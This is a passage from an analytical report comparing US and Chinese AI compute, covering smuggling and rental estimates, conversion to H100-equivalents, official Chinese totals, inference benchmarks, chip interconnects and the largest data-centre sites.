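Other estimates are lower, but they aren't independent. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from June 2025, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of under 20,000 to almost 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure to simulate 2025, and Epoch adapted the paper's method for its dealer count. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, when the Supermicro indictment became public.

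Most of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's smuggling estimates comes from which chips they assume were smuggled. Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which are worth about 2.5 H100e each. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch's estimate for those two years is about 466,000 chips, equal to 660,000 H100e, while ChinaTalk's is 452,000 H100e. Without a unit, "450,000" could refer to either estimate, and the two differ by about 200,000 H100e.

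The evidence that chips are smuggled on a large scale is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the total number. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace restricted chips to China through university purchases and traders in Southeast Asia.

If Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e replaces the 452,000 in ChinaTalk's table, the chips on Chinese soil come to 2 million H100e, or 10 percent of the world total. Epoch's low estimate gives 8 percent, and its high estimate gives 15 percent.

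### Rented chips

Remote access is the largest entry in ChinaTalk's table and the least certain. ChinaTalk gave each known project a range of possible sizes, then multiplied the sum to allow for undiscovered contracts. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and tender documents point to rentals in America, Europe and other parts of Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none gave a figure.

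*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower and an upper limit. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e. After setting aside what American laboratories use, the post estimates that Chinese firms could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million of these. The upper figure, added to the chips in China, would give Chinese firms more than half the world's compute. It is best read as a sign of how little cloud companies disclose, because other customers may well have rented the chips it counts.

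People also disagree about how useful these chips are for training. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't matter much, which seems right, because during training the chips exchange data mainly with each other, inside one site. An engineer in Beijing can start a run in Johor and collect the finished weights weeks later. The reader thought that China's limits on sending user data abroad were probably the greater obstacle.

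Rented chips can also disappear from a country's total overnight. When Epoch published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese firms to rent advanced chips outside China, subject to checks on their identity and intended use. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) has since closed a gap that had let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy the best American chips, according to backlist's *BIS says AI chip exports to China-headquartered firms abroad need licenses*. That measure alone would still let a subsidiary rent chips that a Malaysian company had bought. Washington restricted remote access itself in November, and Gavekal Technologies' *Chips* predicts a sharp squeeze on Chinese AI companies, with the effect depending on enforcement.

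If enforcement ended every contract in ChinaTalk's estimate, China's total by access would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100e, but its total by territory would stay the same because no chips would move. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's compute. On ChinaTalk's figures, they make up slightly more than half. Much of the compute China can use therefore depends on smuggling and remote access, which Washington is trying to stop.

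### Dividing a country's chips among firms and uses

Whatever rule is used to assign chips to countries, a national total is a poor guide to how much compute any one laboratory has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates this for five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI, now part of SpaceX. It counts chips as used by a laboratory if they are available to it, regardless of how busy they are.

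OpenAI is the easiest to estimate because it disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch assumed that this mostly meant power for the computing equipment and that OpenAI's chips resembled the mix Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier. It then divided the power by what each type of chip needs, including its share of the server around it, and added up the results. This gave 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million. OpenAI, a single American company, was thus using about as much compute as ChinaTalk finds located in China.

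Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, but about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Another part is used to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a best guess that Google DeepMind gets slightly under half, so DeepMind may not have had more compute than OpenAI. In mid-2025, Meta split its chips about evenly between its AI laboratory and the systems that rank posts and advertisements, though it has since shifted towards the laboratory.

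The five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's share is about 11 percent with the three-month delay and 14 percent with the six-month delay. Most of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics. A large part of America's lead in national compute is therefore in uses such as ranking posts on Instagram. These uses matter commercially, but Meta would have to reassign its chips from them to train a leading model.

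Even deciding which chips belong to a firm is sometimes a matter of convention. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and counting that compute as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's estimated total by up to a quarter. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic. The deal left the owner and the national total unchanged, but it gave a competitor roughly half the compute xAI had been using at the end of 2025.

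CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that how China's chips are divided matters more than the total: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." It gives the example of xAI's run on about 100,000 GPUs in Memphis, which it says China has enough chips to match. It suggests China could possibly keep up as American clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000 GPUs.

China certainly has enough chips for that on any of the three rules, but one laboratory would have to control that many. Epoch's figures on users can't show whether one does, because so far they cover only American developers. With figures for both countries, an analyst could compare America's lead in total compute with its lead between the five largest laboratories in each country. If those leads were 8 to 1 and 10 to 1, the American laboratories' share of their country's compute would be 1.25 times the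 Chinese laboratories' share of theirs, and China would not have made up for its smaller total by concentrating it. Even so, one of the five Chinese laboratories could have far more compute than the others, which a ratio between groups would not reveal.

The leading American laboratories are likely to take a growing share of the world's compute. Through 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's grew threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and kept growing at that faster rate, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years. National totals would then better indicate how much compute the leading laboratories have, at least in the United States.

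### Countries A and B after assigning the chips

Suppose A has 200,000 chips on its soil, none used by foreigners, and B has 100,000, of which firms from a third country use 20,000 under long contracts. Firms from A and B neither own nor rent chips abroad. Counted by territory, A leads 2 to 1. Under the access rule, A has 200,000 chips and B has 80,000, so A leads 2.5 to 1. If the foreign firms in B were A's, A would have access to 220,000 chips.

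## Converting different chips to a common unit

Once an analyst has decided which chips belong to a country, the next step is to convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's rated 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's rated 8-bit speed)

Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H20 at 296 trillion. An H20 is therefore worth 296 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.15 H100e, and the 1,495,352 H20s in ChinaTalk's estimate come to only 223,658 H100e. The main legal imports and Chinese-made chips convert as follows:

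| Chip | Number in China | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | 1.00 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 498,971 | 0.77 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,798 | 0.34 |
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | 0.32 |
| Cambricon chips | 170,000 | 44,030 | 0.26 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | 0.15 |
| Alibaba T-Head chips | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Baidu Kunlunxin chips | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |

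China has fewer than half as many 910Cs as H20s, but the 910Cs have more than twice as much total computing power. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips, including those from a few smaller makers, add up to about 4.4 million chips but only 1.37 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's B200, which is popular with smugglers, equals about 2.5 H100e, so 90,000 of them would match all 1.5 million H20s.

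### Where the rated speeds come from

Nvidia's specifications for the H100 also give an 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second, twice the figure above. The higher speed applies only when half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, a condition called "sparsity". Most real models don't allow this, so analysts use the lower, "dense" speed. Dividing another company's dense speed by Nvidia's sparse one would wrongly halve that company's total.

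Huawei's speeds are less certain. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), sources most often rate the Ascend 910B at 320 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but variants of the chip range from 280 to 400 trillion. The 910C is rated at about 800 trillion at 16 bits and has no published 8-bit rating, so Epoch AI assumes that it runs about twice as fast at 8 bits, as the 910B does. Without that doubling, a 910C would be worth 0.4 H100e instead of 0.77, and China's 650,000 910Cs would come to about 260,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

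The assumption is probably fair for inference but generous for training. The 910B's 8-bit rating is for whole numbers (INT8), while developers who train in 8 bits generally use a floating-point format (FP8). When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its V3.1 model, it said it had tailored the model's FP8 format to the next generation of Chinese chips, according to the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). That suggests the chips then on sale did not handle FP8 well. A 910C that has to train at 16 bits runs at about 0.4 times the speed of an H100 training at 8 bits.

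### New generations and old chips

A stock of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs equals about 32,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) if the chips are A100s, which came out in 2020, and about 250,000 if they are from the current Blackwell generation. Nvidia's sales have moved quickly towards the faster chips. The Decoder reported that by January 2026 the Blackwell B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue, and the H100 less than a tenth.

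The average computing power per chip can change noticeably within a few months. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because Google was buying more powerful models. The average per TPU therefore rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e.

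Some chips newer than the H100 are slower. Amazon's Trainium2, from late 2024, has about 66 percent of the H100's rated speed. Amazon said it would have a million of them, or about 660,000 H100e, running by the end of 2025, a figure that You and colleagues match to its site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says Huawei does not plan a chip to match Nvidia's H200, which counts as one H100e, before the last quarter of 2027. So a Huawei chip will probably still count as less than one H100e for most of 2027.

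Old chips also make up a smaller share of world compute as the total grows. The computing capacity of all AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a country that bought no chips for a year would lose 70 percent of its share while its GPU count stayed the same. If the world had 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and growth had been steady, it had about 560,000 at the end of 2022. China's A100s, which it had bought by then, would have fallen from about 11 percent of the world total to 0.3 percent over those three years.

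Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Chips also wear out, and ChinaTalk does not subtract the ones that have failed. This probably has only a small effect, because the oldest chips count for little in H100e. If every A100 and A800 in China had failed, the total on Chinese soil would fall by about 100,000 H100e, or 6 percent.

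### The precision of China's official total

China's official total of 1.59 million PFLOPS for the end of 2025 comes from the National Data Administration. Neither Global Times nor China Daily (2026), which reported the same total when the industry ministry announced it in January, gave its numerical precision. A reader converting the total to H100s could therefore divide by any of three plausible H100 speeds, with very different results.

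| Precision assumed | H100's speed (trillion operations a second) | China's total in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 24 million |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1.6 million |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 0.8 million |

The 32-bit answer can't be right, because it is larger than Epoch's estimate for the whole world. It is so large because the H100 is about fifteen times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, while the rule of thumb about halving the bits predicts a factor of two. The chip has special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers at low precision, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic doesn't use them.

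The agency measured computing power at 16-bit precision. Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese state news service Xinhua in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (roughly, "Report: China's intelligent computing power ranks second in the world"), labels the figure "FP16", for 16-bit floating point. The middle row of the table is therefore the right one, and it agrees fairly well with ChinaTalk's estimate for computing power located in China.

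Dividing a 16-bit total by a 16-bit speed gives nearly the same answer as the H100e formula, because most AI chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The total and the speed need to be at the same precision.

Other Chinese sources give the official total for other dates at the same precision. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025), a report on AI infrastructure by the government research institute CAICT, gives the earliest figure. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, and Xinhua (2026) give the later ones.

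| Date | Official total (exaFLOP/s, 16-bit) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |

Xinhua reports growth of 177 percent in the year to June 2026, which matches the growth between the first and last rows, so officials seem to have used one method throughout. The pace of growth is harder to explain. The total rose by about 800,000 H100s in the second half of 2025, but Epoch estimates that Huawei sold about 530,000 H100e in all of 2025, and ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled that year is 312,000. Some of the increase may come from chips that owners bought earlier and switched on late, or from data centres that officials had not counted before.

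The series also can't be extended back to 2024 with the figure in the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), its report on "Digital China" for that year. The report gives 280 exaFLOP/s, but that figure is measured at 32 bits and covers all of the country's computing power. Comparing it with 1,590 would wrongly suggest a nearly sixfold increase.

### The "6,000 times" story

In April 2026, Malaysia's The Star reprinted a South China Morning Post article under the headline *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The article starts from a press conference on 21 April, where Zhang Yunming, vice minister of industry and information technology, announced that China's intelligent computing capacity had reached 1,882 exaFLOP/s. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) covers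 the same announcement but doesn't state the numerical precision behind the figure.

The "current estimates" in the headline were China's entries in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, which come to about 0.3 exaFLOP/s (1,882 divided by 6,000). The article says the two figures are not directly comparable, because Chinese owners hold back their best machines and the ranking uses more demanding arithmetic. It says the official total would fall to roughly 120 to 230 exaFLOP/s at the TOP500's precision. That would still be 400 to 700 times the TOP500 figure, mostly because so few Chinese machines are on the list.

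Adding one system, LineShine, to China's earlier entries would have cut the multiple from 6,000 to about 750 without adding any chips to the official total. LineShine joined the list two months later at about 2.2 exaFLOP/s.

At 16 bits, the announced 1,882 exaFLOP/s is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. That is unsurprising given ChinaTalk's estimate from about the same time, which does count AI chips and put the total in China at 1.8 million H100s.

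### Memory and the H20

Measuring every chip at the same precision makes their arithmetic speeds comparable, but memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic speed, often limits a chip that is answering users. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights stored in 8 bits each, so it takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on either an H100 or an H20. To generate each token for a single user, the chip must read all the weights once. The H100 can do this 48 times a second and the H20 can do it 57 times, so a single user gets an answer faster from the H20. Each token also requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. The H20 can do enough arithmetic for about 2,100 tokens a second, so one user needs less than 3 percent of its arithmetic capacity.

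Serving many users at once uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. When each read of the model's weights serves 37 users, the H20 generates about 2,100 tokens a second and reaches its arithmetic limit. The H100 generates about 1,800 with 37 users, but it overtakes the H20 at about 44 and could in theory reach 14,000 tokens a second with nearly 300.

But the chip also has to store a record of each conversation, known as the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token. This model leaves 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory for those records, and 26 of the H20's 96. If the conversations are long, an H100 may run out of memory well before it has enough users to benefit from its faster arithmetic.

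The H20 is much slower than the H100 at reading a long prompt. A chip can process thousands of words of the prompt each time it reads the weights from memory, so its arithmetic speed is the limit. A 10,000-token document would take the H20 at least 4.7 seconds and the H100 about 0.7 seconds.

The example therefore supports ChinaTalk's view that the H20 is a strong inference chip when prompts are short or the system has already processed most of the text. The choice of unit greatly affects China's total because China has more H20s than any other chip. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, China's H20s would be equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their total in H100e.

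Memory bandwidth would be a poor universal unit too. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives its bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes a second, about 43 percent more than the H100's. But Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reproduces figures from Amazon's cloud business in which the H200's throughput is only about 9 percent higher. The benefit of extra memory bandwidth evidently depends on the model and on how the operator runs it.

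### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, an index of chip speed, memory and links, on 9 November 2026. Jason Li (2026) introduces it in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index models how chips behave when running AI agents.

Epoch first sets the same workload for every chip. It then estimates each chip's throughput, the number of tokens per second it can produce for all users together, and divides this by the throughput of Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 sold in racks of 72. A chip with half the GB300's throughput scores 0.5. Multiplying each chip type's score by the number sold and adding the results gives the inference capacity of the whole stock.

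A comparison needs a fixed workload because the same hardware can give very different results. Nexithon Technologies describes a November test of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, in which 72 chips handling 1,536 requests at once produced 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 for each user. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to 804. A supplier can truthfully advertise either the high total or the fast answers, but a customer can't get both at once.

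On the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, but its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Converting to H100e by 8-bit speed therefore understates the GB300's capacity about tenfold for this kind of work. Part of the difference comes from the links between chips, since a GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight, although both use the same silicon.

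That leaves a factor of about 13 between a B300 and an H100 in servers of eight. Two features of the B300 probably explain much of it. SemiAnalysis lists the B300 at 13,500 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, nearly seven times the H100's 8-bit speed, and the H100 has no matching 4-bit floating-point mode. The B300 also has 268 gigabytes of usable memory, more than three times the H100's. Agents need a lot of memory because their sessions can run for hours, and SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the memory that holds their records.

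If the records don't fit in memory, the chip has to process old text again. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested this with 512 coding agents on a server of eight B300s. Nexithon Technologies reports that with only the chips' own memory, 60 percent of the server's work on prompts repeated earlier work. With shared storage for the records, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour, though its H100e total was the same in both tests. WEKA sells such storage, so the workload may have suited its product.

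Measurements by Artificial Analysis support the direction of Epoch's result. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can serve per megawatt. A rack of GB300s served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, roughly 20 times as many as the H200, according to Forkast. A GB300 draws more power than an H200, so the gap per chip should be even larger.

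The same test also shows how much two chips of the same generation can differ. AMD's MI355X, which competes with the Blackwell chips, served only 3,551 agents per megawatt in an eight-chip server that the testers set up themselves. AMD's engineers might have gotten a better result, since software alone can change results severalfold.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li applied the index to Epoch's sales data and found that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold. Total 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold, so the average unit of 8-bit speed came to provide about 1.8 times as much agent capacity. Old chips also lose share faster when measured by agent capacity. A country that bought nothing that year would have kept 38 percent of its former share of the world's 8-bit speed but only 22 percent of its former share of agent capacity.

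Counting in H100-equivalents (H100e) undervalues Blackwell chips such as the GB300 for running agents. This matters for comparisons with China because Washington has kept Blackwell chips off the legal Chinese market. On Epoch's index, 100,000 GB300s could run as many agents as 2.5 million H100s, though they count as only 250,000 H100e. A Chinese company that rents a modest number of GB300s in Malaysia might get more agent capacity from them than from a much larger number of older chips at home. H100e also undervalues the H20 relative to the H100, which complicates the comparison.

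### What H100e is still good for

People who use H100e know its faults. ChinaTalk, for example, says that memory and software matter too, and that it uses rated speed only "until we have something better". The index is arguably better for agents, but it doesn't replace H100e for other purposes.

Rated speed works best for training. The chips process large batches of text together, so each read of the weights serves many tokens, and arithmetic is more often the limit. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports Nvidia's own results for its new generation, with gains of up to 2 times in training but more than 10 times in agent throughput per watt. Training runs are also measured in FLOP, so an analyst can calculate how long a given run would take on a stock of H100e. A score in GB300 equivalents doesn't allow that calculation.

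Another advantage is that the inputs are simple. Companies publish the speeds of most chips, so two analysts with the same list will get nearly the same total, except for products like the 910C. The ratios in an inference index, by contrast, change with the workload chosen. The Institute for Progress estimates that building a supercomputer from H200s instead of Blackwells would cost about 50 percent more for training and between one and five times as much for inference, depending on the work. Nvidia marketed Blackwell as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference, but the institute notes that this figure leaves out the difference in price.

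Epoch still uses both units, and a good comparison could do the same, but the most useful thing an analyst can publish is the number of chips of each model. A total of 223,658 H100e could mean 1.5 million H20s or 90,000 B200s. The H20s would have about eight times the combined memory bandwidth, while the B200s would be far easier to use for training a large model. Readers can convert the counts for each model to whichever unit suits their question, including units invented later, but they can't recover those counts from a total.

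### Countries A and B after conversion

Under the access rule, A has 200,000 chips and B has 80,000. Suppose A's chips are similar to Huawei's 910C, at 0.77 H100e each, and B's are similar to Nvidia's B200, at 2.5 H100e each. A then has 154,000 H100e and B has 200,000, so B has 1.3 times as many H100e as A with only 40% as many chips.

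## Checking whether the chips can work as one machine

The links between chips limit how much of a country's computing power a laboratory can use to train one model. During training, the chips exchange data many times a second, and a chip has to wait if it lacks results from the others. A total in H100-equivalents leaves out this limit because it counts all the country's chips as one pool.

### Why training chips wait

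One H100 running at its full 8-bit speed would need about 8,000 years to do the computation behind Grok 4, so engineers spread a training run over tens of thousands of chips. They usually combine three ways of dividing the work. They can give each group of chips a complete copy of the model and different text, then combine the groups' adjustments to the weights at the end of each step. They can put different layers of the model on different chips, each passing its results to the next. Or they can split every layer, so that each chip does part of one large multiplication and needs the other chips' results before it can start the next layer.

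The groups of chips pool their adjustments only once per training step, but chips that share a layer have to exchange results at every layer, so splitting a layer across chips takes much faster links.

Suppose a chip calculates for 100 milliseconds, then must send 18 gigabytes to its neighbours and receive 18 gigabytes from them before any of them can continue. The link speeds in this table are real and measured in one direction.

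| Where the link is found | Speed (gigabytes a second) | Transfer time | Time spent calculating, if the chip calculates and sends in turn | Time spent calculating, if it does both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips | 900 | 20 ms | 83% | 100% |
| Inside a server of H100s | 450 | 40 ms | 71% | 100% |
| Inside a server of H800s | 200 | 90 ms | 53% | 100% |
| Between servers | 50 | 360 ms | 22% | 28% |

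The chip has the same rated speed in every row, so it adds the same amount to a national total, even though in the last row it spends more than 70 percent of its time waiting. The last column shows why engineers work hard to make chips send data while they calculate. A transfer then adds no time if it is shorter than the calculation, but if it is longer, the chips have to wait for it to finish.

Faster chips need faster links to deliver their full speed. If an H100 calculates for 100 milliseconds and then waits 40 for data, a chip 2.5 times as fast with the same links would calculate for 40 milliseconds and still wait 40. Each step would take 80 milliseconds instead of 140, so a chip rated at 2.5 H100e would do the work of 1.75 H100s.

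### The same chip in a server and in a rack

Inside either an eight-chip server or a 72-chip rack, each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Data that leaves an eight-chip server travels over an ordinary network at about 50 gigabytes a second per chip, 18 times slower. (Nvidia usually advertises the faster figure as 1.8 terabytes a second, which adds up both directions, so a careless comparison can be wrong by a factor of two.)

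The chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured the difference on 22 May 2026 in *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. Both systems ran the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on the same software, with weights stored at 4 bits and prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each. In both systems, some chips processed the prompts while others generated the answers.

DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its large layers contains 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only eight of them. Engineers put the experts on different chips, so the chips have to send each token to its experts and then collect the results, which takes about 120 exchanges in each pass through the model. On the 72-chip rack, SemiAnalysis could spread the experts over as many as 32 chips without leaving the fast links, while on the eight-chip servers it never used more than eight chips.

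| Speed each user gets (tokens a second) | Tokens a second per chip, 72-chip rack | Tokens a second per chip, 8-chip servers | Rack's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15× |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35× |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23× |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39× |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30× |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30× |
| 275 | 103 | 126 | 0.82× |

The most striking row is for 125 tokens a second, where links alone make a chip more than four times as productive, though it is also one of the less certain rows. SemiAnalysis lists a run on the servers at 126 tokens a second per user, but its nearest runs on the rack are at 91 and 164, so the 4,130 appears to be an estimate between them. The rack's advantage is real either way, since it produced more per chip at 164 tokens a second per user than the servers did at 126.

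The rack's advantage disappears at both ends of the table. When users accept slow responses, the chips have time to wait for data. When users want very fast responses, each chip handles so few requests that the best set-up on either system spreads the experts over only eight chips, which the servers do just as well. The rack's 1.9-fold advantage in Epoch AI's index falls in the middle of this range. A rack costs only about 13 percent more per chip-hour, so at 125 tokens a second a million tokens cost $0.15 on the rack and $0.58 on the servers.

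So although a company can scatter its servers across a continent, a large model needs a group of closely linked chips at each place.

### The A800 and H800

The American export rule of October 2022 restricted chips that had both very fast arithmetic and links of 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reports the same limit. Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly 600. Within weeks, Chinese server makers were offering the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, an Nvidia spokesperson said the new chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit.

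Nvidia then did the same to the H100. The resulting H800 runs at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), in which engineers at DeepSeek describe the H800s they trained on. Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China* had wrongly inferred 300 from a Reuters source.

The engineers avoided splitting layers across chips, because that relies on the links inside each server, which Nvidia had slowed. They put different layers on different chips instead, and used a method called DualPipe to overlap calculation with the exchanges between experts. In the example above, an H800 that calculates and sends in turn spends 53 percent of its time calculating, but one that does both at once doesn't wait at all. Nvidia hadn't slowed the connections between servers. Each server had eight network cards of 400 gigabits a second, or 50 gigabytes a second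 per chip, which is as fast as the connection between the far newer B200 servers in SemiAnalysis's test.

The 2022 rule therefore overlooked that engineers could write software to make up for much of the lost link speed, and that a chip with full arithmetic speed still added its full share to the computation a laboratory could do. The US Commerce Department acknowledged this a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that other chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced that link speed would no longer be a test.

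ChinaTalk counts each H800 as a full H100e, and DeepSeek's results suggest that this is roughly right for training. It is probably too generous for serving users quickly, because DeepSeek's engineers sometimes split layers across chips to shorten the wait for each token, and the H800's slower links then matter.

### The largest sites

If links decide how many chips can work on one model, the size of a country's largest site matters as well as its total number of chips. Epoch AI estimates the sizes of sites mostly from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had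 enough cooling for AI chips. Three of them were running, judging by blurred fan blades, which showed that fans were turning, and what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower in one image.

Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling about four months before each one opened. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the roughly 1,112,000 H100e that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives for SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis. Even if Horinger were at the top of its range, Colossus 2 would be about eight times as large.

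At full rated speed, Horinger would need about 36 days for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and Colossus 2 would need less than three. If Huawei's chips have to train at 16-bit precision, Horinger's time doubles.

America's lead in the size of its largest site is 14 to 1, about twice its lead in total compute by territory. That ratio uses Horinger as China's largest site, which it may not be. Cottier and Bye surveyed China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one run by the company VNET in Ulanqab and the other a Huawei campus in Wuhu. But according to a table Epoch AI compiled around the middle of 2026, Alibaba's site in Zhangbei has had about 130,000 H100e since January, which would make it much larger than Horinger but still only 12 percent of the size of Colossus 2.

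The largest site that a Chinese firm can use may be outside China. The same table lists a data centre with 280,000 H100e, without a named user, in Nusajaya in the Malaysian state of Johor. Oracle's cluster for ByteDance is also in Johor. If they are the same site, ByteDance has access to a site more than three times the size of Horinger.

In August 2024 the largest site had 80,000 H100e, almost exactly Horinger's size now, and the record has doubled every seven months since. By this measure China's sites are about two years behind. DoNews cites an eight-month gap in models, which the size of the largest site overstates even more than the national total does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100e at Horinger by early 2028. Meta expects to have 3.7 million by then at a site called Hyperion, according to Epoch's table, so the gap between the largest sites is likely to grow.

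Site figures are also upper limits on the size of a single machine. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and stand within roughly 10 kilometres of each other, even if they are not networked together. Colossus 2 has three users (Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division), so no single training run is likely to get all of it. Site rankings also depend on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second at 946, although Colossus 2 has more computing power.

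### Huawei's large systems

Huawei's individual chips can't match Nvidia's, so it connects more of them. Liao's *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet* says that "Huawei's real bet is interconnect." The best-known result is CloudMatrix, which joins 384 Ascend chips in 16 racks so closely that software can treat them as one computer. According to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, the system uses 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip, to turn electrical signals into light and back. Each module draws power and can fail.

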